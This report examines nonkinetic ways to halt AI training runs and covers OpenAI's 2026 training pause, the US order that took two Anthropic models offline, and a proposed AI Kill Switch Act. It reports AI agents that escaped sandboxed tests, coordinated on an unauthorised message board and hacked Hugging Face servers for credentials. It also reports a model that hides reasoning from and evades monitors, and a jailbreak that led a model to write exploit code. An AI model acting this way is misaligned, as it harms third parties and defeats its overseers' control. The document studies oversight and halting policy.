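# Nonkinetic ways to halt a dangerous AI training run, and how reversible each one is

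## What a training run depends on, and five tests for a way of stopping it

A training run is the continuous computation, lasting weeks or months on many processors, that produces an AI model or trains an existing one further. A government, a company or a rival state may judge a run too dangerous to continue. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives four reasons why: people could lose control of the resulting system, malicious actors could misuse it, the race to build it could end in war, and its owners could gain extreme power. Nonkinetic ways to stop a run, which use no physical force, include a legal order, a refusal to supply cloud service, chips, money or electricity, cyber sabotage, and shutdown functions built into the chips. How much any of them achieves depends on what the run needs and how well it can recover from being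 stopped.

### What a run needs

A training run produces a model's weights, a very large set of numbers. At each step, the chips process a batch of text, measure how badly the model predicted it, and adjust the weights slightly. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence trained its largest model for 450,000 such steps, each on about 34 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

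This work is done by AI chips, which are processors specialised for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. The processing power they supply is called compute. A large run commonly uses tens of thousands of chips, according to *MoFa* (2025), a study of training performance. Data centres house, cool and connect the chips, which need a lot of electricity. The K2 Team's Nvidia H200 chips are rated at 700 watts each, so 100,000 of them would draw 70 megawatts, excluding cooling.

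Some developers own this equipment and others rent it. Meta trains on its own private cloud. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent run in which the developer Reflection relied on an outside provider to repair failed machines. The difference matters for a halt because a provider can withdraw service from a developer that rents. Staff matter too, though less from hour to hour than one might expect. Reflection kept two people on call around the clock, and software handled most faults without them.

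### Two kinds of training, often in several places

Pre-training gives a model most of its knowledge by having it predict text. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks, a checking program scores the results, and the training software adjusts the weights to favour whatever worked.

The K2 Team used most of its compute for initial training, but Reflection used more than twice as many chip-days for reinforcement learning (about 10,500 chips for roughly four weeks) as for initial training (6,144 chips for 21.9 days). An order covering only initial training would have missed most of Reflection's compute, and one covering only reinforcement learning would have come too late to prevent a usable model, since one already exists when that stage begins. Barnett and colleagues accordingly treat restricting training, restricting later training and restricting use as separate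 capacities, and an authority may have one without the others.

A training run may also be spread across several sites. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Meta engineers, explains that a cluster of more than 100,000 chips inevitably spans several data-centre buildings. Reflection's reinforcement learning was even more spread out. The simulated environments in which its model practised ran on more than 20 clusters, in two clouds and four regions, and its software sent new work away from any cluster that failed. Closing one site may only delay a run like that by slowing it, whereas a halt means that the computation stops, whether for hours or permanently.

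### Why an interruption seldom destroys a run

Large training runs stop often. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions, roughly one every three hours, during 54 days of training Llama 3, Meta's main language model that year, on about 16,000 chips. Meta had planned 47 of these. The other 419 were unexpected and mostly caused by faulty hardware, and a single failed chip could force the whole job to restart. Yet the run spent more than 90% of its time on useful training, and only three interruptions needed significant manual work.

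Checkpoints explain the gap between those figures. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model in training and a record of how far the run has got through its data. After a failure, software replaces the broken machine, loads the latest checkpoint and resumes training. The K2 Team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps and copied completed ones to Amazon's storage service, so that a failure of its own storage would not destroy every copy. The team also returned to earlier checkpoints on purpose when training went badly. In the first phase of its largest run, it went back by more than one checkpoint interval 29 times, once by 4,217 steps out of 210,000, and still finished the model.

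Reflection's record from 2026 shows more precisely how much time each stop takes. Its initial training included 103 recoveries. The median time to the first resumed step was 9.7 minutes, but the chips then took most of an hour to return to full speed, so a typical restart took about an hour in all. Several power failures made the entire fleet of chips unusable, and the project continued after those too.

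Scale makes the problem worse. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 chips, with up to 10 minutes to restart, which would leave 44% of the time for training. They divide the chips into groups that each hold a full copy of the model, so that when one group fails the others continue, and useful time rises to 80%. Meta built this to cope with broken hardware, but a run with this design can also keep going when outside interference disables part of its equipment.

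All these stops were short, and the developers were trying to end them. Checkpoints preserve the model's state, but a stop of several months would still put the developer's rental contract, team and lead over competitors at risk. The published failure records don't measure that risk.

### What a stop costs: an illustration

Suppose, in round numbers, that a run uses 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each, or $200,000 an hour in total. If the run saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes, a sudden stop loses an average of 15 minutes of work, worth about $50,000. If the chips then stand idle for two weeks, the idle time costs about $67 million.

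The half-hour interval is realistic, since Meta's large runs save a checkpoint every 100 steps of about 20 seconds, or roughly every 33 minutes. The price is somewhat low. In mid-October 2026 an index of actual transactions put the Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, at $2.74 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The newer B200 rented for $6.75 an hour in September, the Korean reporter 정 (2026) found in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. At the B200 price, the lost work would cost about $169,000 and the two idle weeks $227 million.

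The ratio between the two costs stays the same whatever the price. For an idle period *D* and a checkpoint interval *T*, idleness costs 2*D*/*T* times as much as the lost work, which here is 1,344 times. The target therefore loses far more from staying offline than from the initial shutdown, so a brief interruption, however dramatic, puts little pressure on a developer who expects to resume.

The $67 million estimate is based on the assumption that the chips would sit idle, which may well be wrong. Reflection used its cluster for other purposes for 1.7 days in the middle of initial training, then resumed the run. A developer ordered to stop one run could use the same chips to serve customers and recover much of the money. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out salaries and whatever the developer loses by launching late.

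### Who might halt whom

The developer is best placed to stop its own run because it has the controls and the logs, and it can resume from a checkpoint whenever it likes. Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that OpenAI voluntarily paused frontier training in August 2026. However, the developer also has the most to gain from resuming early.

A developer's home government can legally require it to stop, and can send inspectors to check that it has. Suppliers (chipmakers, cloud companies, electricity utilities, banks) can each withhold one input, either by choice or because a government requires it. If a government required the cutoff, the supplier cannot restore service until that government allows it.

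A rival state has no legal authority over the run, but it can apply economic pressure or act covertly. Under one proposal, rival states would deter one another's AI projects by threatening sabotage. A rival state learns what is happening inside the data centre largely by spying.

States could also act together by treaty, each stopping runs on its own territory and checking on the others. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide "Compute Pause Button" for runs that exceed a set number of arithmetic operations. Regulators would have to keep lowering that number, because better methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute. Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to one part of such a treaty, periodic inspection of data centres, but states would still have to agree to it.

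### Five tests

Speed is the time from the decision to act until the computation stops. A developer with working controls may need only minutes. A restriction on next year's chip deliveries may have no effect on a run that already has its chips, even if it hampers the next one.

Verifiability is how well the actor and outsiders can tell that a run has stopped and stays stopped. Al Ramiah and colleagues distinguish setting a rule (like a tax code), enforcing it (like deducting tax from wages) and verifying compliance (like an audit). "Enforcement without verification invites covert circumvention," they warn. Verification is hard here because, as the failure records show, a large run stops several times a day for innocent reasons, so a pause is weak evidence that it has been halted. Chip activity is also weak evidence that the run is continuing, since the chips may be doing permitted work.

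Reversibility needs three questions, because the answers come apart:

- Can the actor withdraw the measure?
- Can the run then recover?
- What lasting effects remain?

A government can withdraw an order in an afternoon, but by then the developer may have lost its rented chips to another customer. A saboteur can't withdraw the damage, but the run might recover from a checkpoint within the hour. Even if the run recovers completely, the developer may stop trusting a supplier and spend the next several years building a replacement. Barnett and colleagues want any halt to be designed to be reversible, so that work can resume "once safety is assured."

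Collateral harm is harm to people, services or firms other than the targeted run. It depends heavily on what else uses the same input. The K2 Team's chips, for instance, also served other workloads, so cutting off the whole cluster would have stopped those too. Stopping a run can also have effects outside the building. Meta found that when tens of thousands of chips started or stopped together, power demand could swing by tens of megawatts, which strained the grid.

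Escalation means retaliation, or a move by either side to more severe measures. The risk of it depends as much on who stops the run as on how they do it. A cloud company that suspends a customer may face a lawsuit, while a foreign intelligence service that stops the same run may face a much more serious response.

A halted run can restart because the actor lifts the halt or because the target evades it. The actor lifts a halt after deciding that the danger is over or that the halt is no longer worth maintaining, whereas evasion means the measure has failed. Checkpoints make evasion possible in principle, because a developer with a saved copy and access to other chips can continue somewhere else. Reflection used five different arrangements of its training hardware during reinforcement learning without losing the model's progress. In practice, the supply of chips probably limits evasion. 정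 found that the rent for even the old H100 rose 22% in a month in 2026 because buyers could not get enough newer chips, and tens of thousands of spare chips with a fast network between them are not easy to find at short notice.

### What no halt can recall

Stopping a training run does not affect copies of its files already stored elsewhere. The final weights of the K2 Team's largest model take up 758 gigabytes, less than an ordinary external hard drive holds. The team has published them, along with the weights of five smaller models, 380 checkpoints from across the stages of training, and the training code. Anyone who downloaded a checkpoint could resume training from it, given enough chips, even if a government ordered the team to stop.

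Theft has the same effect as publication. A checkpoint from the middle of a run is a working, if unfinished, model, and a copy stolen before a halt survives it. Barnett and colleagues conclude that once a dangerous system exists, restrictions have to move from training to use, and that preventing its use becomes very challenging once the public or malicious actors have the weights. In their plan for a late, worldwide halt, they hope to exempt consumer computers unless sufficiently advanced models have already spread.

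## OpenAI's two-week training pause in 2026

A voluntary pause by the developer is the easy case to compare the others against. The best documented one is OpenAI's, from the summer of 2026. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that this was the first time the company had paused any of its AI development over safety concerns.

### The intrusion, and how long it went unnoticed

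In July 2026 OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in finding and exploiting software flaws. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the model's full ability. It ran the model as many separate agents, each in an isolated environment that should have had no internet access. Some of the exercises may have been impossible. Agents that got stuck found a way onto the internet, exchanged messages, and searched for answers in the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of its servers and obtained credentials and some private data. No person had directed them to do this, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

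The dates in OpenAI's technical report on the incident show that the company had several chances to stop the tests sooner:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have.
- On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym test and advised that the test did not need to stop.
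- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed an internal service, OpenAI took that service offline and removed the agents' access. It resumed cyber tests two days later.
- On 16 July Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems.
- On 19 July another alert led OpenAI to investigate. The next day it connected its own models to the Hugging Face intrusion, and on 21 July it said so publicly.

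The alert that exposed the first break-in at Hugging Face came eight days after the break-in and almost eight weeks after the first warning sign. Better sensors would have solved only part of the problem, because on 27 June the staff had an alert, correctly worked out where it came from, and let the test continue.

OpenAI stopped the active ExploitGym tests quickly once it understood what had happened, but stopping the model itself took longer. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work that used the model's family, and on 25 July the company ended all training and use of the model behind the intrusion. On 29 July, staff shut down one more checkpoint from the family that they had missed. Even with full control of its own machines, OpenAI needed ten days from the alert to find and stop every copy.

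### What stopped and what carried on

A second problem emerged in early August, when tests suggested that Astra, a model OpenAI was preparing for release, might reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability in OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from only a broad goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had this level of capability and was pausing any Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Astra had no part in the Hugging Face intrusion, but another model from the same family had broken into OpenAI's internal systems on 19 July.

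Forlini points out that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at this threshold, so the pause was a little less voluntary than it sounds. But OpenAI wrote the framework and was rewriting it that same month.

The company described the wider pause on 18 August, in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). With its later statements, the picture is as follows:

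| Work | Stopped | Resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models running code or using internet-connected tools in research clusters | Immediately after the incident | Case by case, under new controls |
| The research model behind the intrusion, and models derived from it | 25 July | No date announced |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, including some of Astra's | No date announced | After two weeks |
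| The largest planned reinforcement-learning run | No date announced | 28 August |
| Astra work below the new security standard | 7 August | Case by case, with much of it still stopped on 18 August |
| Some smaller experimental runs | No date announced | Still on hold on 1 September |

The two-week pause applied to only one kind of training, on some models. OpenAI continued smaller-scale training, other research and work on its products, and it announced no pause in pre-training.

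It's also unclear whether OpenAI interrupted the largest run or delayed its start. On 18 August the company called it a "planned" run that "remains on hold", which suggests a delayed start. Two weeks later it said it had "restarted" a run that it had "previously paused". Both descriptions could be accurate if the run had begun and then stopped with most of its planned work still ahead, but OpenAI hasn't said whether that happened.

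### The restart and Astra's release

In mid-August, OpenAI said it would train and test at smaller scale before going ahead with the largest run, to check the models' behaviour, confirm that the safeguards worked, and gather more evidence of alignment (that the models act as their developers intend). 杨 reported in *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练* that Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's safety and alignment work, said things were still far from back to normal. OpenAI restarted the run ten days later. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) explains the restart only by saying that the new safety and security requirements were in place. The company didn't say how much evidence of alignment it had considered enough.

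In the same post, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was a Critical model and argued for releasing it anyway. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test modelled on the July incident, with exercises that tempt a model to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. Sol did so in 56% of trials and Astra in none. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after first saying that it could not rule out the Critical level, and initially restricted the model's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

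These results come from OpenAI's tests of its own product, but they are better evidence than a bare assurance because they address the specific failure that led to the pause.

### The new rules and what they cost

OpenAI's main change was to monitor far more of its internal work. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to other AI systems, which examine the model's reasoning and actions in more detail. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes this pause as automatic, but OpenAI says people still initiate it and fully autonomous shutdown is a goal for later. OpenAI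 also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

The second half hour matters most because it reverses the burden of proof. In June, the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. Under the new rule, staff who had traced an alert to real misbehaviour could hardly have called it a false alarm, so they would probably have had to pause the test.

The response begins only when monitoring detects something, however, and OpenAI was not running its monitors of models' reasoning on the July tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Future models may be harder to catch. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers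 told it to try. OpenAI also found Astra better behaved overall, so the worry is mostly about a later model that is both evasive and badly behaved.

Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for running the models it covers. Heath (2026), in *Will Anthropic slow down?*, stresses that this is not 20% of everything OpenAI runs internally, but still considers the extra compute substantial.

OpenAI gave no figure for the cost of the pause itself, citing only "great cost and delays". Experts told Forlini that investigating the hack probably used between $4 million and $15 million of compute. The earlier estimate of $67 million for two idle weeks doesn't apply, because OpenAI's chips were not all idle. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had moved compute and researchers to alignment and monitoring, so gains in safety work offset part of the loss in training.

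### What outsiders could check

The public accounts of the pause all trace back to OpenAI, and no outside inspector has publicly confirmed that the training stopped, when it stopped, or that it stayed stopped for two weeks. According to InternetUA's *OpenAI уповільнила розробку моделі Astra після інциденту зі зломом Hugging Face* (2026), which summarises a report in The Guardian, OpenAI would not say when the slowdown had begun.

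The security company CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's main findings about the incident. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI systems, received about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. They took no payment from OpenAI, but their agreement with the company limited them to the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face attack and excluded the safeguards, the planned fixes and the claims in OpenAI's own report (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Nobody asked them to check the pause, and judging by the published scope, they couldn't have.

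METR has since called for outside investigators to have much broader access, including the ability to run the models involved and analyse the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. State authorities may obtain information sooner through legal action. In August Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI about the incident, and other states asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A subpoena can produce records of a pause only after the event, so it is of limited use for checking whether a run is currently stopped.

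A company can pause part of its training without outsiders noticing, as Anthropic's case shows. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's decision with Anthropic's position that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Two days later Heath, a well-connected reporter who follows both companies closely, still couldn't tell that Anthropic had paused any training, and wondered whether it had better-aligned models, weaker ones, or warning signs it hadn't discussed. On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks after security incidents of its own. Most of that training had already resumed by then.

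### The pressure not to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reported. The argument is that a careful developer that stops alone will fall behind and lose its ability to do useful safety research, leaving the least careful developers to set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* sets out a second argument, that requiring a pause at some level of danger gives the company a reason not to admit its model has reached that level.

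The second argument seems sound as a description of incentives, but OpenAI's conduct is a counterexample. It announced that Astra might be Critical the day after reaching that conclusion, although its own policy then required it to slow down. The first argument is harder to judge from this case because two weeks is too short to test it. OpenAI released Astra within a month, and there is no public sign that it has fallen behind its rivals. A six-month pause while rivals kept training would be very different. OpenAI's policy already allowed for competitive pressure. According to Fortune (2025), the company said that year that it would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one.

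Commentators disagreed mostly about how much the pause promised for the future. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed it as a possible guide for handling later safety concerns. Steven Adler, a former employee, told Nolan that it was a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, expected the length of such efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment internally. Both companies were preparing to go public at the time, and Heath thought the market would probably have reacted strongly if OpenAI had already been listed. Senator Bernie Sanders had asked the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause AI development altogether, which neither company came close to doing.

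More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow the most advanced AI development if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Anthropic wants such a mechanism to be lawful, verifiable and effective "as soon as possible". Until one exists, each company decides for itself when to stop and when the danger has passed.

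### Judged on the five tests

A cooperative halt can be fast once someone decides on it, but OpenAI decided weeks after the first warning signs and then took days to find every copy of one model. Verifiability was poor because outsiders had only the company's word. Reversibility was excellent, since OpenAI could lift the pause whenever it chose, but this is also a weakness because a voluntary halt lasts only as long as the developer wants. OpenAI's largest run was going again within six weeks of the July discovery, and the main lasting effects are stricter rules and a higher compute bill. Collateral harm was small because customers kept their service, though the freeze apparently also covered some safety research. The risk of escalation was close to nil because nobody had reason to retaliate. The main danger to OpenAI was that its rivals would keep training.

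## The US order that took two Anthropic models offline, and the AI Kill Switch Act

OpenAI chose when to pause and restart, but a developer under a government order controls neither. The nearest American precedent came in June 2026, when the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take its two most powerful models offline for 18 days. That order stopped people from using finished models but did not restrict training. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill now before Congress, would create a dedicated shutdown power with much the same limit.

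### Three days from release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the jailbreak led Fable to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

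On 11 June, Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, as Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI*. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic the order the next day.

The order gave no notice and took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) records that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. Anthropic had taken both models offline by 10 p.m.

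Officials had made informal demands before that, but accounts differ. The blog post *Amazon Told the White House to Kill Anthropic Fable Model*, by flyingpenguin, cites Axios as reporting that a 1:30 p.m. call gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the models but no details of the threat. A White House official told Politico that the order was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* relays another Politico report that officials spent about 24 hours seeking a voluntary withdrawal, so even on the government's account Anthropic had only about a day. The 90-minute deadline seems to have been for voluntary withdrawal, since it passed more than two hours before the letter came.

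### A licence requirement for one company

The letter was an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, can use one to privately tell a single company that it now needs a licence for particular exports, without publishing a draft rule or waiting for comments. The bureau has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

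Such an order can be issued quickly partly because it skips interagency review. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that the Anthropic letter had not gone through that review and had not needed to, S&P Global (2026) reported. The State, Defense and Energy departments would have had a say in an ordinary licence application.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for a licence before any "export, re-export, or transfer (in-country)" of the models to any destination or any foreign person, as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). This was formally a licence requirement, not a ban, but in practice Anthropic had to cut off access first and negotiate afterwards because non-compliance carried criminal and civil penalties.

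American users lost access because of the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The order therefore covered a French student in Ohio as well as a user in Paris, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees. US citizens and permanent residents could lawfully have kept their access, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut out everyone.

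### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick relied on two powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. One lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. Because the second power concerns only certain countries, it is an odd basis for an order covering every foreign person.

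Lawyers disagreed mostly about whether a user of a hosted model receives any "technology". The user sends a prompt and gets an answer, while the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, argues that this is not a "release" under the export rules, because the user never sees the weights, architecture or source code. Commerce could answer that access eventually gives away the technology, because a rival can train its own model on huge numbers of the hosted model's replies, a practice called distillation. The essay counters that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

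The history also counts against Commerce. Mayer Brown cites advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which the bureau treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls, and all three were still on its website. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, and the bill would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) is more sympathetic to the government and calls its legal framework "facially plausible". The weights are the clearest example of controlled technology, but a control on weights alone would not affect ordinary users. A model's answers might also count, because the rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks. The Harvard essay objects that Lutnick restricted the models themselves and did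 not specify any dangerous outputs or controlled items.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground" and might also conflict with the constitutional protection of speech. Other statutes looked no better as a legal basis. For example, the emergency-powers law behind US financial sanctions covers some cloud services, but it bars controls on "informational materials", which may include a model's replies.

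The objections look stronger than the defence, mainly because of Commerce's own published opinions. But the objections did not slow the shutdown. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, 11 days after the models went offline, and Commerce withdrew the order a week later. Even a legally doubtful order can work for as long as the company would rather comply than risk prosecution.

### Why this was not a halt to training

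Lutnick's order governed who could receive or use two finished models. It did not require Anthropic to stop any training run, and customers could still use the company's other models. Anthropic even trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and replies, as part of getting the controls lifted.

The order affected some of the people who build models. Rozenshtein warned that controlling the weights could lock out researchers needed to fix the fault that worried the government, and in the longer run make it hard to recruit foreign talent. A similar letter about an unfinished model could slow a laboratory that relies on foreign staff. But an export rule covers only transfers, so it would not apply to a company training a model on its own chips in the United States with American staff.

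### The terms of the reversal

Senior Anthropic engineers went to Washington within two days, but by 16 June the talks had reached an impasse. Lutnick first eased the controls on 26 June, exempting certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's foreign employees, from the licence requirement for Mythos. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that more than 100 US companies and agencies regained access. Fable stayed offline until Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access from 1 July.

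Lutnick's final letter listed three commitments by Anthropic, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane: to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to new models for testing. Its new classifier blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also raises more false alarms during routine coding.

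Anthropic got its models back, but Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that the letter gave no criteria for doing so and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

### What the shutdown cost users

Anthropic described Fable as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Most could switch to an older Claude model or a competitor's product, so the main effect on them was lower quality. Businesses that had built products around Fable had a bigger problem. Spencer Fane points out that the 18-day outage was longer than the short ones that service contracts usually compensate, but shorter than the ones that let a customer terminate.

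The order was meant to prevent cyberattacks, but it deprived security teams of a tool they were using to find flaws before attackers did. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the shutdown also stunted the cyber capabilities of US allies. Gloster, a former White House cyber official quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #3*, said that defenders had limited time to prepare for AI-assisted attacks and that the restriction shortened it.

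The shutdown may affect trust in American AI for longer than the outage lasts. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) warns companies abroad that they could lose American AI tools their operations depend on. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that one reaction in Europe was to call the shutdown "a wake-up call".

### Whether the order was political

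Anthropic and the administration were already fighting when the export order came. The Pentagon had wanted a contract to use the company's models for "any lawful purpose", and Anthropic had insisted on exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The government then told federal agencies to stop using the models and labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it had never given a US business. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order as further proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company.

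Critics also pointed to the weak technical case for the order. Anthropic found that several weaker models could spot the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. The government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other companies' models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result an "arbitrary, post-hoc system" and suggests that officials were not seriously frightened.

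David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, denied that the order was connected to the Pentagon dispute. He said that the jailbreak gave access to something like a cyber weapon, and that the government acted reluctantly after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Kessler told the House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of Commerce, makes such assessments.

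Officials had other reasons to distrust Anthropic. The government had approved 111 organisations for access to an earlier version of Mythos, and Anthropic later added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of links to China. OpenAI also came under pressure, and it agreed to a government request to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to approved customers. Anthropic refused a request, so the difference in treatment doesn't prove bias.

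The government's defence is weakest on the evaluation of the safeguards. According to Anthropic, the centre that Kessler named went on to test both the original safeguards and the new ones, and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That is hard to reconcile with an emergency so urgent that the company got only a few hours to respond, though it doesn't show that the motive was revenge.

Kessler also told the committee that developers now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process for sharing models with the government before release. An executive order of 2 June had created that process and explicitly stated that it did not require licensing. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only.

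### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced H.R. 9917 on 23 July. Lieu's office complains in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law" in June. The bill would give a similar power a clearer legal basis, a stated trigger and a right of appeal.

The AI Kill Switch Act would cover an AI system if its development used more than $100 million of computing power at US cloud prices, the company offers it to others, and the company and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt.

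The revenue test could exclude new models, which cause the most concern. Fable 5 earned nothing in 2025 because Anthropic had not released it yet, so on a literal reading the Act would not have applied to it in June 2026. The Department of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions every year and could perhaps close that gap.

Under the text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Any of these would qualify:

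- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- the system hiding a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

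The last two need not involve any injury or loss, and the fourth is broad enough to cover fairly minor misbehaviour. Brad Carson, whose group Americans for Responsible Innovation supports the bill, praised it for letting the government act when a system "poses a credible risk" of catastrophe, but the emergency clause applies only after an incident has happened. A jailbreak like the one in June, where people get round the safeguards but nobody has yet suffered serious harm, doesn't clearly fit any of the triggers.

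The bill doesn't count incidents during red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) or other structured testing. This exemption could matter a great deal, since developers find much dangerous behaviour in tests. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face intrusion began in such a test. A lawyer could argue that the exemption ended when the agents escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment.

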